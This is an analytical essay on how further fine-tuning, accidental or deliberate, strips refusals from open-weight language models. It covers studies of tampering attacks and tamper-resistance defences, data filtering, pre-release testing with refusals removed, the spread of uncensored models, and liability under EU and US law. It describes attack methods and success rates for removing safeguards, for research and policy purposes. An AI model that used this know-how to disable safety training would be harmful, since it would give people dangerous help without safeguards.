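Further training can weaken an open-weight model's refusals, even when the person doing the training wants to keep them. Refusals look like a sturdier safeguard than a content filter because they come with the weights, while anyone running the model can leave out a filter.

### A learned behaviour

A language model gains most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text. That text usually includes some material on poisons, weapons or fraud. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and seems to leave most of that knowledge in place.

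In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, extra safety training until it gave no unsafe answers in their test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and its refusals failed. To see what had changed, they measured how far the model leaned towards refusing or complying at each of the layers that process a request in turn. In the fine-tuned version, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew more. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safety-trained version into the fine-tuned one, refusal regained 96.9% of its original lead over compliance.

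The fine-tuned model could apparently still recognise a dangerous request, but it no longer refused. This would explain why the damage was easy to repair. In both model families that Guo and colleagues studied, ten examples of proper refusals were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero.

Whoever holds the weights decides whether to repair refusals that further training has weakened. A provider can test a hosted model after a customer fine-tunes it, but anyone can change a downloaded copy without approval. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make doing so burdensome.

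### Refusals lost by accident

Guo and colleagues tested how ordinary fine-tuning can affect refusals by training two small models on harmless, general-purpose questions and answers. They then gave each model a standard set of dangerous requests and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 examples | After 100 examples, lighter method | After 5,000 examples, lighter method |
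|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Llama's rate of refusals and other safe answers fell from about 94% to 25% after training on 100 harmless examples. The lighter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA did no damage at 100 examples, but by 5,000 Llama had lost much of its safety training.

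More safety training beforehand did not make the refusals last. Guo and colleagues trained both models on thousands of extra refusals, which reduced unsafe answers to zero, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 60% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. Choosing the harmless examples least likely to conflict with the safety training helped somewhat, but more than half of Llama's answers were still unsafe.

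A careful company might see less damage than this. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after training on the same 100 examples, and a company that noticed such a drop would probably discard the model and start again. Qwen's result is more worrying because its score fell only from 74% to 70%, so a company that checked only whether the model was still good at its job could easily have missed the loss of refusals.

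Narrower tasks can have a similar effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Google model, Gemma-2-2B, even with the lighter method. Fine-tuning on harmful material weakened it more. These experiments all used small models, so they don't show how often the largest open-weight models lose refusals in this way.

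### Deliberate removal

Removing refusals on purpose is cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that even a model that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, might not withstand an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each kind of tampering, they tried many variations and kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, a model that agreed to everything but talked nonsense would have counted as dangerous.

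All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective tampering. Most of the models were small, but larger ones were no more resistant in preliminary tests. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached 0.86, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 0.93.

Hossain and colleagues also measured accidental damage to refusals. Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Both figures come from a search for the most harmful outcome, so typical accidents are probably milder. A company that loses refusals by accident also has good reason to restore them once it finds out, unlike someone who removed them on purpose.

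### Training a model to resist

Since 2023, researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the model refuses even after the attack. Others scramble the model's internal representations of harmful material, so that an attacker's fine-tuning has little to recover. A third approach lets harmful fine-tuning remove the refusals but makes it ruin the model's general abilities as well.

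*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a simulated-attack method called TAR and described it as the first to prove robust under rigorous testing. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a scrambling method. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), ordinary changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point or different training software, were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

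TAR also made the model much less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose to use such a model, so the defence would protect very little in practice.

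Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and outside tests across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences tested by other teams have lasted several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the figure of several hundred steps for methods that try to make a finished model forget a subject.

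Zloczower and colleagues argue that defences fail because the developer must settle on one before release, and the attacker can then train for as long as it takes. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each one protects against a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes or stops after a few steps. They then tested six of the defences on four models at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release.

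That result would count even a tiny increase, so the average increase is more informative. It is large, at 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability.

A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reported one of the year's better results. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a long attack, records the total change the attack makes to the weights, and trains the model to stay safe when that change is applied. Reusing the same recorded change for many training steps reduces the computation needed. The main tests attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three collections of harmful examples.

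| Test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Unsafe answers with ordinary safety training | Unsafe answers with PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Largest improvement | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Same requests, most damaging collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut unsafe answers by about two-thirds in one case and by about 6% in the other, although the two cases differed only in the material the attacker used. An attacker can choose that material, so the smaller improvement is the better guide to deliberate misuse. The developers ran these tests themselves, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for independent tests. In the PATCHER tests, 91% of answers were unsafe with TAR, compared with 56% with ordinary safety training.

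Defences may still be useful against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short run with few harmful examples, a defence called Booster, with its settings tuned, reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it had little effect on the full attack. Such a defence could protect a company whose training data happens to contain some harmful material, but it wouldn't stop someone willing to train the model for longer on more harmful examples.

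### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. If the model has no detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious, removing its refusals will not give users that knowledge.

To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms associated with biological threats and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

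The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated those defences.

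But 300 million tokens is small for AI training. The models were originally trained on 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and they expect that getting good training material would be harder. The collection they used contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, and it was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Nobody has measured how much a truly dangerous collection would cost or how well it would work.

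Models trained on filtered data still did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of harmful topics prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. A model that can search the web could therefore find some of the information its developer left out of the training data, although its user could have searched for the same pages.

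Filtering training data also doesn't seem to produce lasting refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text with toxic and harmful content removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such knowledge. A developer could therefore use filtering to keep a model from helping with pathogens, but probably not to keep it from producing harassment or propaganda.

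*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise form of filtering, which removes individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. It uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. It was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger.

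Filtering can also remove knowledge that some users need. A hospital, for example, would have no use for a model that knew no medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to steer a subject's knowledge into particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them later. In tests on biology articles from Wikipedia, this method removed the subject with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, and the removal withstood hostile fine-tuning, but the method made training less efficient. A developer could in principle keep the full model on its own servers and release only the reduced one.

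Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. With refusals removed, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved.

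### Testing with the refusals removed

A developer can remove a model's refusals before release to test how dangerous it would be if someone else later removed them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model in 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

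They first trained the model to comply with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

One biology test shows why open-weight models need to be tested after retraining as well. The model as released scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have measured how reliably it refused without revealing its knowledge of the subject.

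OpenAI compared the retrained versions with o3, a hosted model that it had already judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

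The study may have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited and their software tools simple, and that more elaborate tools had improved results in other research. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which better tools might reduce. The tests also measured steps towards an attack, not whether anyone could carry one out.

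The assessment also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI gave considerable weight to how much gpt-oss added to the open models already available, and found that it added little. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is free to download. But if each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can lead to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

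Such tests seem to be rare. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public sign that developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed, though some may do so privately. Small developers can fairly object to the cost, but a basic version, which removes the refusals and measures what the model can do, is much cheaper than OpenAI's test.

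### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to make one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been intentionally removed, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. In the last few months of that period, after new software had automated much of the work of removing safeguards, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338.

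10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj (2025) that profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so some of them still refuse fairly often. Another earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), reports 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. These totals can't show a trend because the studies used different search methods and may have treated copies differently. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify what it found and did not check the results by hand.

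Downloads give some idea of demand. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. A few popular models account for much of this, since even the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million. There must be far fewer users than downloads, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

Many users of these models may have no harmful purpose. A novelist or a security researcher, for example, may be tired of refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend the models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest, such as general chatbots and tools for processing documents, were ambiguous.

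Taking down an original does little to limit its spread once others have copied it. One account had published 936 of the repackaged copies before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that downstream copies are still circulating. However, three accounts made 52% of all the repackaged copies, so a hosting site could slow the spread by acting against a few large distributors.

### What a developer could certify

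No developer can truthfully promise that an open-weight model will keep refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well these models' safeguards work in the real world as a key evidence gap. A developer could still certify something narrower. The wording and figures in this table are invented.

| What the developer certifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate at release | "On 1 December, the unmodified model refused all 1,000 dangerous requests in this test." |
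| Resistance to a stated amount of retraining | "After fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about this subject, the model still scored no better than chance on this test." |
| A limit on the capability | "With its refusals removed and after $1 million of further training, the model stayed below this threshold on these biology tests." |

The refusal rate is the easiest to establish. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. Measuring it is useful because models differ greatly even before anyone alters them. The unaltered Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 for harmfulness in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. But the measured rate applies only to the model as released.

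A certificate of resistance can mislead unless it specifies the attack in some detail. PATCHER's developers could truthfully report 18% unsafe answers after one attack and 71% after another. The certificate should include the worst result, who ran the test, and how much the defence reduced the model's general ability. A developer could honestly certify that refusals survive only a small amount of hostile retraining. Resistance to harmless fine-tuning is a more realistic promise, and valuable to business customers, if the developer states which tasks, methods and amounts of data it tried.

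A limit on the capability is the most informative of the three because it doesn't depend on the refusals surviving. However, it depends on how hard the testers tried, covers only the subjects they tested, and can become outdated as attackers get better methods and tools. It suits dangers that require rare expertise. But any model that writes fluent English can write a threatening letter, so no developer could certify that such a model lacks that ability.

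Developers also cannot get the capability certificate for models that exceed the threshold once their refusals are removed, which are the models for which a certificate matters most. They can still certify how often such a model refused on the day of release, but they cannot certify that it will refuse anyone who has downloaded it.

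## Who answers for a model after someone else modifies it

A developer's duties for an open-weight model don't necessarily end when it publishes the weights. It may seem unfair to blame the developer when someone else removes the model's refusals, if the developer can't truthfully promise that the model will keep refusing. The argument for ending its duties at publication is that a duty requires control, and the developer's control ends when it publishes the weights. Both premises are partly true, but they support a much narrower conclusion.

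### Duties without control

A developer's control over a model matters most when the law requires the developer to act. Nobody can recall a model from thousands of strangers' computers, so a law ordering a developer to do so would punish it for failing to do something impossible. A law requiring the developer to ensure that every copy keeps refusing harmful requests would be unfair for the same reason.

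A duty to pay for harm does not always depend on fault or control. Employers often have to pay for injuries their staff cause, even when the staff were well trained and supervised. In many countries, manufacturers have to pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. These rules put the cost on the business that profits from an activity and can insure against its risks. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them, which is a fair objection to making it pay, but that objection is about profit rather than control.

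People can also be responsible for losing control of something. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't stop a child from picking it up an hour later, but could have kept it at home. Likewise, under the wiretap law CALEA, carriers have no excuse if their own delay made compliance impossible.

### What the developer still controls

The second premise is true of copies that other people hold. But before release, the developer chooses what the model learns, how to test it and whether to publish it. After release, the developer can still warn users, correct the documentation and ask a hosting site to remove an altered version.

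A developer keeps control of a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's own service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the provider or the customer modified the model.

So the argument rules out duties to supervise or repair copies that the developer can't reach, but not duties the developer can perform before release, such as removing the model's refusals in a test and measuring what it can then do.

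### Release as a choice

The main reply to the argument is that the developer chooses whether to publish the weights and can foresee the results. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed were in circulation by early 2026, so a developer can expect that someone will remove the safeguards from its next popular model.

Foreseeability alone can't determine who is responsible, since a knife maker also knows that some buyer will eventually stab someone. A duty of reasonable care requires weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $50 million a year in benefits but raise the annual chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. If the chance rises by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year and publication seems reasonable, but if it rises by one in 100, the expected harm is $100 million a year and publication doesn't. Nobody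 can estimate such probabilities precisely, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about almost every powerful model.

Defenders of open release answer that the benefits are large and easy to overlook. Open weights help researchers, protect privacy, and let a start-up build on a free model instead of depending on a company it competes with. If developers had to pay for every misuse of an altered copy, many would stop publishing weights, and the largest companies would find it easiest to continue.

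These are good reasons not to impose heavy duties on every open-weight model. They are less convincing for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, although safety researchers want access to those models too. EU law makes a similar distinction. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, partly because, according to the guidelines, they support research and innovation, but the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations).

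### The one-third rule

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. But the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other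 general-purpose model. The Commission's help desk for the Act still gave this test in April 2026.

A common approximation shows how high this threshold is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore used

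6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the model on one million tokens uses

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 4.8 × 10^16 operations,

which is five million times less than the threshold. To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

A change that removes refusals can be even smaller. Guo and colleagues undid most of the refusals in a model of this size with 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the model saw it once, the training used one hundred-millionth of the threshold compute. Compute is a reasonable measure of how much someone has taught a model, but it is a poor measure of whether they have removed its refusals, because that requires teaching it almost nothing.

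The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties, so the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. With a lower threshold, a small company would need legal advice before adapting a model to its invoices. The rule is also fairly predictable, since a company can usually calculate the compute it used more easily than the modified model's effect on society.

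However, the rule can leave nobody responsible for a dangerous change. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original providers have duties, the organisation need not test the resulting chatbot or reduce its risks, and neither must the original provider, because it didn't do the fine-tuning. Much the same gap can arise when a modifier stays below the one-third threshold.

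Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add a short assessment of a modification's likely consequences. A modifier would become a provider if the assessment found major risks, however little compute the change used. This would cover the hate-speech chatbot, and probably the deliberate removal of refusals from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. It would also make the law less predictable. A careful company might have to assess every harmless adjustment, while someone who removes refusals on purpose might skip the assessment.

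The Commission may already have some room to act, because its one-third test is only "indicative" and a tiny change could still significantly affect systemic risk. But a modifier could reply that, under the guidelines, providers can't use safeguards to argue that a model falls outside the systemic-risk class. If refusals don't take a model out of that class, removing them arguably reveals a risk that was already there.

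The guidelines may put more responsibility on the original provider than on the modifier. They justify the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, and providers must assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. If so, the provider of a systemic-risk model should account for the removal of refusals before publishing the weights. Providers of models below that class have no equivalent duty.

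A newer EU rule avoids the compute problem by regulating the safeguard directly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers companies that put a system on the EU market "without reasonable safety measures" against such images, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that removes the filter from an image generator and sells the result as an app could therefore breach the ban without using any training compute. The ban applies to systems, so it may not cover someone who publishes only weights.

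### The Code of Practice and licences

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to comply with these duties and is separate from the code on marking. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to adopt safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

A developer can't meet this standard for an open-weight model with refusals alone, because known defences fail against determined retraining. The developer would have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, show that the risk is acceptable even without refusals, or keep the weights private. The Code therefore mainly affects the decision to release the weights. Its measures against weight theft no longer apply once the developer publishes the weights.

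A developer might try to keep some control through its licence. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) lists possible terms for commercial models, including audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and a promise to reimburse the provider for fines that the modifier causes. But such terms could conflict with the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone freely modify the model. The guidelines do allow proportionate safety restrictions on particular uses. A developer can therefore forbid weapons research and keep the exemption, but would probably lose the exemption if it required approval for each modification.

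Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can't use any of these powers against a modifier who doesn't count as a provider.

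### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed a bill with a much broader duty in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

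SB 1047's duty extended to derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Someone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model. That amount of compute is 30% of the bill's threshold for an original model, similar to the EU's one-third rule. But the bill stated that the original developer remained responsible for smaller modifications, while the EU's guidelines only imply it.

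SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. This requirement covered only training and the copies a developer controlled, so a developer could comply while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill thus excused developers from shutting down copies they didn't control, but still required them to take care before release to prevent harm from those copies.

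That seems a sensible division, though the reasonable-care duty left developers unsure how much protection was enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He mainly objected that it regulated models based on size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law imposes no general duty to prevent harm from altered copies. The plan must cover the security of weights, but only unreleased ones. Developers must also report incidents in which unauthorised modification of the weights leads to death or injury. If an open licence permits anyone to modify the model, it's hard to call a modification unauthorised, so that clause may not apply to the most predictable kind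 of tampering. Developers would still have to report a catastrophe under another clause.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The bill that passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the New York State Senate's text, harm by another person counted only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities. The developer must also have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. An earlier Senate draft required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

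The clause in the passed bill is a good answer to the argument from control. A developer would not have been responsible for every misuse, but would have been responsible for misuse that better design could have prevented. Courts would still have had to decide whether publishing the weights was itself a design choice.

That clause never took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then repealed the article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

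| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a risk plan and follow it | Publish a risk plan and follow it |
| Developers with the main duty | Those above the compute and cost thresholds | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
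| Copies that others fine-tune | Original developer's duty covers smaller modifications | No general duty to prevent harm | No general duty to prevent harm |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Someone who modifies a model on a small scale falls outside both surviving laws. The New York State Senate's amended text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, counting any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. A hobbyist who spends $50 removing a model's refusals probably isn't a frontier developer under this definition, because the hobbyist didn't do the original training.

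New York has started to prepare for enforcement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new enforcement team. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are planning duties, and a developer that honestly plans for modified copies may find dangers it would otherwise have missed, but a developer can also write a modest plan and follow it.

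### Machines with missing guards

Courts faced a similar question before AI, when employers removed safety guards from machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process. A worker's hand went through the hole and the machine crushed it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial modification that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

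*Robinson* is the best precedent for the argument that responsibility follows control, because the court rejected outright the reply that a manufacturer is liable for modifications it could foresee. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must design a reasonably safe product, but not one that is impossible to abuse. By analogy, a developer that trains its model to refuse is like the manufacturer that fitted a safety guard to its machine, and a person who fine-tunes the refusals away is like the employer that cut a hole in the guard.

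The analogy is limited because the plastics company altered one machine in one factory, while a single person can publish an altered model for everyone. New York's courts also recognise an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely made usable without the safety feature, such as a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A victim could argue that this exception covers a model released under an open licence to modify it. The developer would reply that letting people improve a model doesn't mean letting them make it dangerous. It's also unsettled whether American product liability law covers models.

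The same court limited *Robinson* in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable modification, even if the modification defeated a design-defect claim. A warning costs much less than a redesign, and the manufacturer is often the first to learn how customers alter its products. The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart, the manufacturer, and 95% to the employer, before a reduction for the worker's own share.

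For AI, a duty to warn would work best against accidents. A developer could state on the model's page that even harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals, and recommend a test to run afterwards. A hospital that adapts the model could then check its new version. The warning would not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, and the eventual victim would probably never see it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

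EU member states must put Directive 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must normally prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

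This differs sharply from *Robinson*. If a developer's risk assessment foresaw that people would remove the refusals, the removal may not be a "substantial" modification, so the modifier may not take on a manufacturer's liability. This rule seems to reward a developer for leaving an obvious danger out of its assessment. But an incomplete assessment could help a claimant show that the product was defective, and regulators may require the developer to consider the danger anyway.

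The original developer isn't automatically liable for a modification it foresaw. It can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. A court would then have to decide whether a model whose refusals can be removed in minutes was already defective, or became defective only when someone removed them. A claimant seems to have an easier case when a model loses its refusals during ordinary business fine-tuning, because businesses can reasonably expect to fine-tune a model that is adaptable.

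Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should treat the same people as new providers under the AI Act and new manufacturers under the Directive. This would be simpler for businesses. But almost no modifier would qualify as a manufacturer if courts relied on the one-third rule alone, so this approach would also need something like the extra risk assessment that Hacker and Holweg propose.

The Directive probably doesn't cover most hobbyists who upload altered models, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a paid app can still be liable for the app.

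### Four possible answers

A legislature could put the main responsibility on the original developer, the modifier, the hosting site or the final user. They differ in what they control, how easily a victim or regulator can find them, and whether they could pay for serious harm.

| Party | Control | Traceability | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | High before release, almost none over downloaded copies | Usually easy | High for large companies, low for students and small laboratories |
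| Modifier | Full control over its own changes | Easy for a known company, hard for an anonymous account | Often low |
| Hosting site | Can remove copies from its own site, but not from users' computers | Easy | Varies, and often less than a large developer's |
| Final user | Full control over how they use the model | Often hard, though an investigation may find them after the harm | Usually low |

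The modifier seems the fairest party to hold responsible when it deliberately removed the refusals, because it could most easily have avoided the danger by leaving them in place. But a duty on modifiers does little if the only clue to the modifier's identity is an abandoned account name. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model so that investigators can test whether the original or the modification caused a harmful output. This test could be misleading when refusals have been removed, because the base model would refuse and the modifier would look entirely responsible, even if all the dangerous knowledge came from the original training. Investigators would also need to test the base model with its refusals removed.

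The final user is the obvious person to prosecute for a deliberate attack, but the threat of prosecution may not deter someone who expects to die or escape, and few individuals could compensate many victims.

Hosting sites can't inspect every upload in detail, and the EU's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores it. But a site can act on a specific complaint, so requiring sites to respond to complaints would be useful, even though a response would come too late for copies already downloaded.

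The original developer is usually the easiest party to find and often the best able to pay. All later copies also depend on its decision to release the model. But making it pay for all the harm those copies cause would hold it liable for crimes it didn't want and couldn't stop, and would make open release very hard for small developers to insure.

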